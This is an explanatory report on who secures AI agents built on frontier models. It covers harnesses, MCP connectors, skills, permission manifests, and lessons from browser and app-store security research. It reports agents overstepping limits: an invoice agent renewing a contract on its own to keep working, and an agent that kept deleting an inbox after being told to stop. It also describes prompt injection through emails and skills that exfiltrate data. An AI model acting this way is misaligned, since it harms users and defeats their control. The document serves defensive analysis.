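# Who secures AI agents that third parties build on frontier models

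## What surrounds the model in an agent, and who builds it?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act: read files, send messages, run programs, pay bills. On its own a model only turns text into more text. The official American definition, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), has the same two parts. An agent system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. (NIST is the federal standards agency.)

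Many companies build agents on frontier models that only a few companies train. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Trellix, a security firm, and Block, a financial company, both run their own agents on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. The labs also supply some of the scaffolding. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software development kit that lets a company embed the core of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its own product. A third party's agent may therefore contain much lab-written software besides the model. Outsiders often cannot find out how anyone secures these agents. The index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries.

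### The agent loop

The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It supplies context, executes tool calls, enforces permissions and stores state, the record of what has happened so far. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, examines the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a technology report for the United Nations University, compared a range of coding agents and assistants and found much the same cycle in each.

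At the start of a task, the harness assembles a prompt, a long text that contains standing instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.

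At this point the tool call is only a proposal, which the harness checks against its permission rules. Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require an approval prompt (a request that a person allow the action), then those that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. If the call passes, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

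The model has only one growing text to work from, in which the user's wishes appear alongside web pages, emails and program output. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to NIST, conceded that an agent has "no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions". But the harness can refuse a call whatever the model has produced, though how much it refuses varies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a harness gives no isolation by itself; isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it. In Codex, the sandbox (a boundary around the files and network that a program can reach) covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Bolin notes that tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

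### Add-ons and layers

Those extra tools are add-ons: third-party components that someone installs into a host program. Agents have three common kinds.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. It may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The harness acts as the "host". In the protocol's architecture, the host enforces consent and keeps the full conversation, so that each server receives only what it needs. Anthropic uses the term "connector" for a server that users attach to their Claude account.

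A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt at startup. When a task seems to match a skill, the model requests the full instructions and may also request other files they mention. It can also have a bundled script run without the script's text entering the prompt. The format is portable, and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* documentation promotes reusing one skill across different products.

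A plugin bundles skills, MCP servers and hooks into one installation. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, regardless of what the model produces. Anthropic warns in its plugin documentation that a Claude Code plugin from any marketplace can run code with the user's own privileges.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model supplies the capability, and the harness is the instructions and guardrails it works under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment covers where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. According to the paper, a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

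Even Anthropic does not use the word "harness" consistently. In that post, it covers only instructions and guardrails, but in an earlier submission to NIST, Anthropic called it the wrapper that lets a model run as an agent. Anthropic also writes in the Claude Code glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A writer for the software company Red Hat objects to this use. He would call the program that drives the loop a runtime, keep "harness" for the instructions, skills and custom tools that developers add, and treat the sandbox as a separate layer, since each has a different owner and fails differently. His point about owners is good, but the broad sense is more useful for security, because the same program drives the loop and checks permissions, and one company can usually fix both.

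Configuration spans Anthropic's layers and consists of the settings, credentials and approvals that a user or organisation chooses. These determine which tools are connected, which folders the agent can open and which actions need approval. The harness, add-ons and configuration together make up the wrapper, which is everything around the model in a working agent.

The wrapper affects an agent's performance quite a lot. Liu reports a benchmark in which the same model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.4% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex. The case that the wrapper also matters for safety rests mostly on argument. Anthropic asks its readers to picture a model that falls for the same trick twice, once in a tight sandbox with few tools and once with broad file access and a store of passwords. The same error does more damage in the second case. This reasoning holds even though Anthropic, which sells models,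 has some interest in directing attention to the other layers.

### An email assistant, part by part

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that reads and answers its customers' email. It rents the model from a lab and builds the harness around the lab's kit. One customer, an accountant, links her calendar through a connector that a scheduling firm wrote, and downloads a skill for "polite client follow-up" from a public marketplace.

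| Part | Who wrote it | Who hosts it | Who updates it | Who configures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The lab | The lab | The lab | The company, which picks the version |
| Harness | The company, around the lab's loop | The company | The company, and the lab for its share | The company sets defaults |
| Calendar connector | The scheduling firm | The scheduling firm | The scheduling firm, at any time | The accountant grants access |
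| Skill | A stranger on the marketplace | The company, in her account | The stranger, if she takes new versions | The accountant installs it |
| Settings and approvals | The accountant, from the defaults | The company | The accountant | The accountant |

She types a request to find an hour with a client next week and send him an agenda. The harness adds her request to the prompt, and the model calls for the follow-up skill, then queries the connector for free slots. The connector returns a list of times as text. The model proposes an email, and the harness either sends it or shows her an approval prompt first, depending on a setting she may never have opened. Counting her, five parties contributed to that message.

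They can't all see each other's work equally well. The scheduling firm can change what its connector returns long after the accountant approved it, which is why Anthropic regards remote tools as the most serious supply-chain risk. A tool on her own machine stays at a version she could inspect. Hosting can also change who is responsible for what. For example, when a business runs the lab's agents in its own sandboxes, Anthropic's *Security model* leaves the sandbox image and network controls to that business. Contracts and law divide the duties further.

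### Four sources of failure

The assistant can do harm in four quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The skill may be malicious. Its author may have hidden in the skill's folder a script that copies the mailbox to an outside server, while everything else, including the polite phrasing, works as advertised.

An add-on from an honest developer can also have a flaw. For example, the scheduling firm's connector might fail to check which customer is making a request, and so send the accountant someone else's appointments. NIST left ordinary software bugs like this one out of its request to focus on the problems that models add, but they still harm users.

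Hostile text can reach an agent without a faulty add-on. Suppose a stranger sends the accountant an email containing an instruction to forward her last ten messages to his address, and the assistant reads it while sorting her inbox. Anthropic uses nearly the same example to explain prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. The categories can overlap, since a compromised connector can return hostile text as well as run hostile code.

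The last source is a harmful action that nobody prompted. The accountant asks the assistant to delete last month's emails and a certain person's emails. She meant only that person's emails from last month, but it deletes both sets. Anthropic gives this example and another in which an agent without email access relays a message by editing a calendar invitation. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that renews a lapsing software subscription so it can keep working, which commits its owner to a contract. Liu cites a reported incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after she explicitly told it to stop. None of these cases involves an attacker. Because the agent also holds valid permission, Anthropic observes, they fit badly with a definition of security incidents that depends on action "without lawful authority".

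### Which layer failed, and did a control help?

Most real failures pass through several layers, so counting them by layer requires a rule. A failure belongs to the layer where it has to be fixed, and any other layer that let it through counts as contributing.

In the case of the hostile email, if the harness sends mail to any address without a check, the company has to change the harness, for example by holding messages to unknown recipients until the user approves them. The model also contributed by complying with the email. The lab can make compliance rarer, but Anthropic itself says that its safeguards, even taken together, are not a guarantee. If the company had built that check and left it on by default, but the accountant had turned it off, the failure would be one of configuration and she would have to fix it. The *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier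 Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes how weak configuration can turn a local manipulation into a wider breach. This is a reason to keep naming the contributing layers even when the main fix is clear.

The connector that leaks appointments is an add-on failure because only the scheduling firm can repair its code. The malicious skill is also an add-on failure, although its author will never repair it and the marketplace or the user has to remove it. A harness that let any skill read the whole mailbox also contributed to that failure. The mistaken deletion is harder to classify because the lab might train the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, or the company might make deletions reversible. When several fixes would work, the best is the one that would also prevent the next case, though people can reasonably disagree about which one that is. The rule identifies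 where a repair belongs but doesn't settle who is to blame or who pays.

A control should be judged by whether infections, losses or the number of compromised users fell, which is a stricter standard than its makers usually apply. A marketplace that reports fewer add-ons requesting mailbox access has measured requests, which are only a proxy for harm. The add-ons that stopped requesting access may all have been harmless, and a thief needs only one add-on that has it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact, so a control has worked if an agent proposes a bad change but the change never reaches a live system.

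Even a real fall in one kind of attack may be offset by a rise in another, which is called displacement. Suppose a marketplace begins to screen every new skill and malicious submissions drop. Users may be no safer if attackers have started buying approved skills from their developers and altering them. Only a count that includes both routes would show this, and often nobody has made one. The control's effect on harm is then unknown.

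### Browsers as a precedent

Agent add-ons are too new to have much of a record by that standard. Browser extensions, phone apps and software packages have a long record, and their parts correspond fairly well to those of agent add-ons.

| Browser | Agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Harness | A harness acts on text that a model produces, as well as on code |
| Extension | Add-on | An extension is code; a skill is mainly written instructions |
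| Permission | Permission | A harness can limit calls to a remote MCP server, but not what the server does with the data |
| Store | Marketplace | A store usually hosts what it lists; a Claude Code marketplace is a catalogue of places to fetch plugins from |

The second row shows the most important difference. A reviewer who reads an extension's code can in principle work out what it does with a given input, though hidden or remotely loaded code makes this hard in practice. A skill's instructions take effect only when a model interprets them, and that interpretation depends on everything else in the prompt. Liu calls a skill file "in operational effect, executable", because the harness issues tool calls based on what the model reads in it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), drawing on experience at the AI search company Perplexity, argue more generally that agents undermine two assumptions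 of older software security: that code and data stay separate, and that execution is predictable.

The accountant's follow-up skill might contain the instruction "keep everyone involved informed of progress". If the assistant has access only to a calendar, this leads to a few reminders. If it also has access to her mailbox and a client's tax file, one model may send a tactful note while another attaches the file and copies in the client's business partner. The instruction is the same in every case, and a reviewer could not have called it malicious.

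Anthropic advises users to audit a skill from a less trusted source before installing it, paying particular attention to its scripts and any instructions to contact outside servers. Reading the skill this way would expose the cruder kinds of theft, but a reviewer needs to run it to learn how an agent will act on its vaguer instructions. The reviewer has to use the same model and tools that customers will have, and a similar inbox, and repeat the test when the lab replaces the model.

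## Do permission systems limit what a bad add-on can do?

When a reviewer cannot predict what an add-on will do, the host program can still use permissions to limit what it can do. The host enforces permissions by refusing any action outside them, whether or not anyone is watching. It also asks for the user's consent by showing what access an add-on requests, which the user accepts or declines. If a system handles enforcement well but consent badly, the host reliably enforces a limit that the add-on's author chose.

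### Enforced limits in Chrome

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed the security of 100 Chrome extensions, the 50 most popular and 50 picked at random. They monitored each extension's network traffic while using it, traced through its source code how untrusted data might end up running as code, and built attacks to confirm the flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions, and the popular ones did no better than the rest.

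Chrome divides an extension into two parts. The content script reads and changes web pages but has almost no privileges. The core has the privileges, such as access to bookmarks or to other websites, but does not interact with pages directly. Google added three mechanisms to protect this separation.

The isolated worlds mechanism keeps the content script's functions and variables in separate memory from the page's, so a hostile page cannot alter them. It also limits the harm from a common mistake. Developers often copy text from a page and insert it again as HTML, which lets any code hidden in the text run. Isolated worlds make that code run as part of the web page, not the extension. Only 3 of the 100 extensions had flaws in their content scripts. The core has no such protection, and the same mistake accounted for 20 of the 50 flaws there.

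Privilege separation runs an extension's content script and core in different processes that can only exchange messages, so an attacker who captures the content script still lacks the core's privileges. Few content scripts had flaws, so this protection was rarely needed. Carlini and colleagues therefore examined what would happen if isolated worlds failed in the 61 extensions whose content scripts had no flaws of their own. In 62% of them, privilege separation would have kept the attacker from using the core's privileges. In the other 38%, the developer had left the attacker a way to use them. AdBlock's content script, for example, could tell the core which function to run, and an attacker could have chosen the one that executes arbitrary code.

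Permissions limit the damage an attacker can do after taking control of an extension's core. The developer lists them in a file packaged with the extension, and an attacker who takes over the extension cannot add to the list. Of the 100 extensions, 27 had flaws in the core, and without permissions each would have given an attacker all of the browser's privileges. With permissions, 12 still exposed every website the user visits, but the other 15 exposed less, including four that exposed nothing. Permissions thus made about half of the flaws much less serious, though what they exposed could still include the user's browsing history.

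None of the three mechanisms stopped the most common attack. Of the 50 core flaws, 44 arose because the extension fetched scripts or data over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter them. In 31 extensions, developers could have prevented at least one vulnerability by following two optional practices that require no expertise: using an encrypted connection where one was available, and inserting plain text as text instead of HTML.

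This is why Carlini and colleagues wanted mandatory rules. They calculated that two bans, on scripts fetched over unencrypted connections and on scripts embedded in an extension's HTML, would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. About 80% of the extensions would have needed changes to comply, but none would have permanently lost a feature. Voluntary fixes had been less effective, since only 19 of the 32 developers the researchers contacted about vulnerable extensions had fixed the flaws by February 2012. Two of the extensions still unpatched were Google's. Partly because of this study, Google imposed slightly stricter bans, starting with Chrome 18, on extensions that used the browser's new features. However, the figure of 47 counts known flaws in a sample, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer users were harmed.

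Carlini and colleagues also left out malicious extensions, because stopping them "requires completely different tactics", such as warnings and scans of the store. Isolation and coding rules make extensions harder to break into, so they do little to stop attackers who write their own. Permissions do limit these attackers, but they choose which permissions to request, so how much they can do depends on whether users accept the request.

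### What users agree to

Android once relied heavily on users to accept or refuse the permissions an app wanted. Google did not review apps at the time. Before each installation, it showed the user a list of these permissions, and the user had to accept all of them or not install the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of those the researchers watched did not know the list existed. Three people volunteered that they used to look but had stopped, which is understandable because about 90% of apps displayed such warnings.

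Few users understood the list either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. The researchers also asked the 25 participants a simpler question, whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, about what guessing would produce.

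In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have abandoned an installation because of permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could describe a case. Felt and colleagues had some hope that this attentive minority might protect other users by writing reviews. About a quarter of the interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Such warnings help only the users who arrive after someone has noticed the problem and written about it.

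Apple adopted run-time prompts in 2012, and Google followed with Android 6 in 2015. With these prompts, an app asks for one kind of access at a time, usually when it first needs it, and the user can refuse and still use the app. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues recorded the decisions of 157 people in the United States on their own phones for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of requests, but about half of them refused at least one, most often because they thought the app shouldn't need the access or would work without it. Those who gave these reasons had at least considered the request. But when the researchers later asked about a sample of the access their apps already had, participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of it.

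A much larger study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), found nearly the same refusal rate. Its 1,719 participants, in ten countries and regions, refused 16.7% of requests over 30 days. They refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. Refusing unexpected requests is a reasonable defence against a torch app that asks to read contacts, but a poor one against a fake photo editor that asks for photos, because users expect that request.

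Cao and colleagues also found that users refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of those without one. The difference may be an artefact, because some apps give their explanation in a separate window, and if the user declines there, the official prompt never appears. The researchers identified 540 such refusals but left them out of their rates. By a rough calculation, adding them to the 1,804 explanations that did precede a prompt would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to more than a quarter.

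Users' understanding of permissions stayed low under the new system. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* that only 6.1% of survey respondents could work out from the prompts what the permissions covered. For example, a user who allows an app to "make and manage phone calls" also lets it read the phone's unique identifier. Android 6 to 9 also let older apps skip the run-time prompts and receive all their permissions at installation, so that those apps would keep working. Of 4,636 users whose phones the researchers examined, 61.8% had at least one such app.

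None of these studies counted infections or stolen data, so the refusal rate is only an indirect measure of protection. Still, permission prompts are unlikely to stop a competent thief when users approve five requests in six and most of those approving misjudge what they are granting. Google Play later restricted which apps could request access to text messages and call logs, so those permissions depended less on the user's judgement.

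### A list that grants and does not restrict

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the agent skills format, includes an optional, experimental field called "allowed-tools" for tools that are "pre-approved to run". If a skill's author lists the tool for reading files, an agent that supports the field can read files for that skill without an approval prompt. The field resembles a permission list, but it does not list everything the skill may use, and it works very differently from a Chrome permission.

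| | Chrome permission | "allowed-tools" entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The extension's developer | The skill's author |
| Effect of listing something | The extension can use it | The agent can use it without an approval prompt |
| Effect of leaving it out | The browser refuses | The agent can still use it, under the harness's usual rules |

The field's name is easy to misread. On the marketplace SkillsMP, one skill's author recommends using the field to "restrict tool access" and gives as an example a "safe-reader" that lists only tools for reading and searching. In Claude Code, an agent that loaded this safe reader could still call the tools for writing files and running commands.

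In Claude Code, the binding limits are the harness's own permission rules, which Anthropic leaves to users and their organisations to set. An organisation can also void the pre-approvals in skills that users sync from their Claude accounts. The pre-approval field has no effect in agents that companies build with Anthropic's development kit, so the maker of the accountant's email assistant would have to control tools in its own code. The kit has a similar option for allowed tools, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that any tool missing from it is still available to the model. To remove a tool, the company has to write a rule that denies it.

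In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured what skills can do and how much of it their authors declare. They collected 6,309 listings from the marketplaces SkillsMP and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody seemed to use. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox while the researchers recorded its activity. In most cases, a model from another company assessed the recording.

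Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. About a third could read files, and nearly as many could write files or send data over the network. Thirteen percent could reach credentials such as passwords and access keys. 5.4% of the skills looked malicious or suspicious. Among the skills with the broadest access, four looked benign for every one that was flagged.

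Skill authors had declared very little of what their skills could do. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The comparison excluded credentials because the format has no term for them. An author can mention special requirements in the "compatibility" field, but a harness cannot enforce them because the field is free text.

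On phones and in browsers, researchers had usually found the opposite error, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of enforcement. An Android app cannot use a permission it didn't request, so its developer has a reason to ask for too much, whereas a skill's author loses nothing by leaving a tool out. It would be unfair to call these omissions dishonest, because the field is for pre-approval, and an author who leaves out the shell may want the user to see a prompt before each command. Listing too many tools is arguably the worse error here, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. The researchers found it in 39% of the lists.

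The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, and nobody outside has checked its output. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict on whether the skill was malicious. They also read 140 of the benign-looking skills in full and found no missed threats. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between what skills can do and what their authors declare.

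### Inherited access

A malicious skill works with whatever access the agent already has, so an attacker who writes one can skip privilege escalation. Intruders in a computer system often need that step because they start with few privileges and must find a flaw that gives them more.

Suppose an accountant gives her email assistant access to her mailbox and calendar, and the assistant loads a skill for polite client follow-up. The skill's instructions enter the same prompt as her request, and they include a line about sending a copy of recent invoices to a "records" address. When the model proposes that email, the harness checks whether the assistant may send email, which it may. The harness does not check whether the instruction came from the accountant or the skill, and this would be hard to check because the model produces one tool call from the whole prompt. Chrome, by contrast, can identify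 which extension is making a request and look up that extension's permissions.

Pandey and colleagues describe this situation with two older terms from computer security. Ambient authority is access that a program has because of where it runs, without needing a specific grant for each action. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority. Here, the skill brings no new privilege, and the email assistant is the confused deputy.

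Scripts in a skill's folder also run with the privileges of the agent's shell unless a sandbox confines them. A remote MCP server, such as the scheduling firm's connector, is easier to contain. It cannot open the accountant's mailbox by itself, but it can return text that leads the agent to open it.

### What an enforceable manifest would need

A manifest is a file that lists an add-on's permissions. A skill's manifest would limit what the skill can do only if the harness blocked everything the manifest doesn't list while the skill is active, and if the format had fields for credentials and network access. Developers have proposed such fields for the skill standard.

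A manifest that grants shell access grants nearly everything else, because a shell command can read files, collect passwords and contact servers. A list of permitted tools is therefore too coarse for the half of skills that seem able to use a shell. A sandbox around the shell would have to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach.

Skill authors are also not a reliable source for the list. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could derive a profile from the skill's own files, sign it and tie it to the exact version inspected, but they have not built or tested such a system. In the meantime, they suggest reviewers focus on dangerous combinations. In their sample, 397 skills had both credential access and a way to send data out, few enough for people to read by hand. Many of these will be legitimate, since a skill that uploads a report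 to an online service needs an access key and a connection.

Refusing undeclared access by default would disrupt many skills at first. In the sample, 4,431 skills had at least one consequential capability and only 770 declared any tools, so more than 3,600 would lose some function until their developers wrote a manifest. Chrome's experience suggests that this disruption is manageable. The bans that Carlini and colleagues recommended would also have broken most extensions, but developers could have repaired all of them. In the same study, many developers had skipped precautions that took almost no effort, which is a reason to make manifests mandatory.

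An enforced manifest would confine the follow-up skill to email, but the skill must read and send email to do its job, and those same permissions would let it steal messages. Allowing it to reply only to people already in a conversation would block the copy to the "records" address, but it would also block the first message to a new client. The harness could ask the accountant to approve each new recipient, but the Android studies suggest she would usually say yes.

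## How well did review work in browser and phone app stores?

When permissions cannot stop an add-on from doing harm, a store can still refuse to list it or remove it later. Google has done both for more than a decade in the Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) and Google Play (Android apps). Researchers have measured the results in each store.

### What review consists of

According to Google's *Android Security 2017 Year In Review* (2018), a program first examines each new Play app using static analysis, which reads the app's code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the app and records what it does. If the program finds something suspicious, human experts examine the app. Google also compares apps with one another, because people who write harmful apps often produce them in clusters. It bans the accounts of developers who submit harmful apps.

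Review continues after publication. Removing an app from Google Play stops new installations from there but leaves existing copies on people's phones. Google deals with those through Play Protect, which scans every app on an Android phone once a day, wherever it came from. Play Protect can warn the user about a harmful app, disable it remotely or delete it. In 2017 the daily scans led to the removal of about 39 million harmful apps. About 35% of new harmful installations took place while the phone was offline, so Google added a scan that works without a connection.

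Chrome's store also vets every new extension before users can install it, as *It's not Easy* (2025) describes. The security company Kaspersky warns in *Malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store* that banning an extension from a store does not always delete it from browsers that already have it.

### A 96.5% detection rate and 50 million infected users

Google staff reported in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) that Google had detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly a tenth of all those submitted to Chrome's store. Its detection system, WebEval, had a 96.5% detection rate, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. But fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection infected more than 50 million Chrome users.

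The two results are compatible because a detection rate counts every extension equally, while harm depends on how many people install an extension and how long they keep it. An extension that lasts 25 minutes has hardly any users, but one that survives can gain them for months. The extensions that escaped detection numbered about 1% of those detected, yet they averaged more than half a million users each.

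Attackers can also resubmit. If each submission had an independent 3.5% chance of passing, someone who submitted 20 versions would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since a store that has caught one version should recognise the next, provided it compares them.

The 96.5% is uncertain because it depends on the total number of malicious extensions, and Google could count only those that somebody had eventually recognised. Jagpal and colleagues found that attackers made money from web traffic and from tracking users, rather than from spam or bank theft, so many of the 50 million probably lost privacy rather than savings.

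Review very likely prevented a lot of harm, because Google removed nearly 5,000 malicious extensions before they were half an hour old. The number of users they would have reached is unknown.

### Late removals from Chrome's store

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied what review had initially missed. They used a daily archive of the store's listings to identify extensions that Google had removed for malware or policy violations between July 2020 and May 2023, and added 184 extensions with known security flaws. Of the 346 million users of these extensions, 280 million had malware, 63 million had extensions that broke the store's policies and 3 million had vulnerable extensions.

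The number of people affected is less clear, because the count includes someone with three such extensions three times and leaves out anyone who uninstalled one before Google removed it. It also leaves out malware that Google never found.

The malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. Hsu and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could also be too high, because older extensions could load material from outside servers, and some may have turned harmful long after their last update. One extension, TeleApp, went eight and a half years without an update before Google removed it for malware, and it may not have been harmful all that time.

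Security flaws lasted even longer. The vulnerable versions had been available for 1,248 days on average, and half of the vulnerable extensions were still in the store, unfixed, two years after researchers disclosed the flaws. As far as Hsu and colleagues knew, Google's review could not detect such flaws. Most of the developers seemed well-intentioned, but many had probably stopped maintaining their extensions, since 60% of all extensions in the store had never received an update.

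Google also seems to have made little use of some cheap signals:

- **The publisher's record.** Thirty developers each had more than 100 extensions that contained malware. Google had removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions for malware, and 434 others by the same developer were still in the store.
- **Similar code.** Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) likewise reports that 86% of infringing extensions were extremely similar to items the store had already vetted.

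User ratings would not have helped identify the malicious extensions. About half had no ratings, and the rest had a median of almost five stars, the same as harmless ones.

An extension can have the same code as a malicious one and still be harmless. Hsu and colleagues found one such extension, G-Eye, which lacked two permissions that the harmful part of its code needed to run. Removing every extension whose code resembles a malicious one's would therefore punish some developers whose extensions do no harm, and Hsu and colleagues recommend only that Google examine such extensions more closely.

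Attackers may also adapt to the review rules. An extension that requests access to every website gets an in-depth review. Malicious extensions tended to list individual Google addresses instead, sometimes nearly 200 of them, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that the developers did this to avoid the in-depth review. If so, counting requests for the broadest permission would make the store look safer than it is.

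Malware still gets into the store. Koi, a company that sells protection against it, reported finding 45 malicious Chrome extensions with 250,000 users in one month of 2025.

### Google Play and its competitors

Android users can install apps from many sources with different standards of review, which allows a comparison that Chrome does not. Kotzias and colleagues, in *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), used records from 12 million devices that ran a security company's app between June and September 2019. They could identify which program had installed the app for 413 million installations. They classed an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it. About 60% of the unwanted files were adware and other nuisances, and the rest were malware.

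| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Distinct files that were unwanted | Risk per install (Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own apps | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |
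| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | unknown |

The last column is calculated from the first two columns of figures. Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative markets as five times riskier than Play, but per install they were about 2.4 times as risky. The fivefold figure compares shares of distinct files (3.2% for alternative markets and 0.6% for Play), which count a file that one person installed as much as a file that a million people installed. Alternative markets delivered less than a sixth as many unwanted installs as Play, whereas multiplying those percentages by shares of installs would suggest about a third as many.

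Google Play still delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installs because most apps came from there. A very large store can harm more people than a small one even when a lower share of its installs is unwanted.

Rates also varied widely among alternative markets. Only 0.7% of the files from Amazon's store were unwanted, close to Play's figure, compared with 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% for Huawei's. Web downloads may matter more than their tiny share suggests, because when someone opens a downloaded file by hand, Android records its own installer as the source and not how the file reached the phone. Some of those users may have wanted the app despite the warnings.

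Play accounts for a smaller share of unwanted installs than of all installs, and Kotzias and colleagues conclude from this that its defences work. This is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without any review, because Play attracts the world's most popular legitimate apps and each install of one lowers the store's rate of unwanted installs. Google's claim that phones using only Play were nine times less likely to get a harmful app in 2017 has a similar weakness, because people who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks in general.

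### How long harmful apps lasted

Google Play looks worse when judged by how long harmful apps stayed available. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, estimated that harmful apps stayed on Play for an average of 77 days, compared with 34 in other stores. Among those other stores, the averages ranged from 28 days at Oppo's to 66 at Bazaar.

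The researchers had no data from the stores themselves, so they used records from 11.7 million devices running Norton's security app. They estimated how long a store offered a file by measuring the time between the first and last installs of that file from that store on those devices. They acknowledge that the file may have been available for longer.

This method makes small stores look quick. Suppose that a harmful app is available for *T* days and that the researchers observe *n* installations at random times. The expected gap between the first and the last is

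*T* × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

If an app is available for 90 days, the expected gap between its first and last observed installations is 30 days with two installations and 81 days with twenty. Play had far more users among Norton's customers than any other store did, so a difference of this size could appear even if every store removed apps equally fast. One file in the study was installed on three devices from Oppo's store within two weeks, and later on 215 devices from Play over nearly five months. Shen and colleagues found the differences between stores statistically significant, but a significance test does not correct for this bias.

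The stores' removal rates are also uncertain. All six large stores appeared to remove at least 91% of harmful files, but a file was counted as removed if no customer installed it again, even if its developer had simply replaced it with a new version. Some apps on Play did change in this way, moving from one family of harmful software to another, and these lasted 250 days on average.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether harmful apps moved from one store to another. Of 197,000 harmful files, about 3,500 appeared in a second store after they were last seen in the first. In most stores, these files then lasted a shorter time than average. The number that moved is small, but the researchers counted only exact file matches, which excludes any app an attacker altered slightly before submitting it elsewhere.

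Shen and colleagues come closest to measuring harm in a case study of fakeapp, a family of malware that imitates banking apps, antivirus apps and other popular software. Between January 2019 and February 2020, the number of its active files on Play fell from 322 to 106, and the number of devices infected from Play fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. They attribute the decline to Google's removals. These figures are better evidence than a count of blocked apps, but without a comparison group, they cannot rule out that the attackers had switched to other malware.

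Apps can also stay on devices after a store removes them. Ordinary security apps on Android can warn users but cannot delete anything, and harmful apps stayed on devices for about 20 days on average. When users changed phones, Samsung's transfer tool copied 14,000 harmful files to more than 35,000 new devices, where they lasted another 93 days on average. A store has an advantage if it can remotely disable apps that are already installed.

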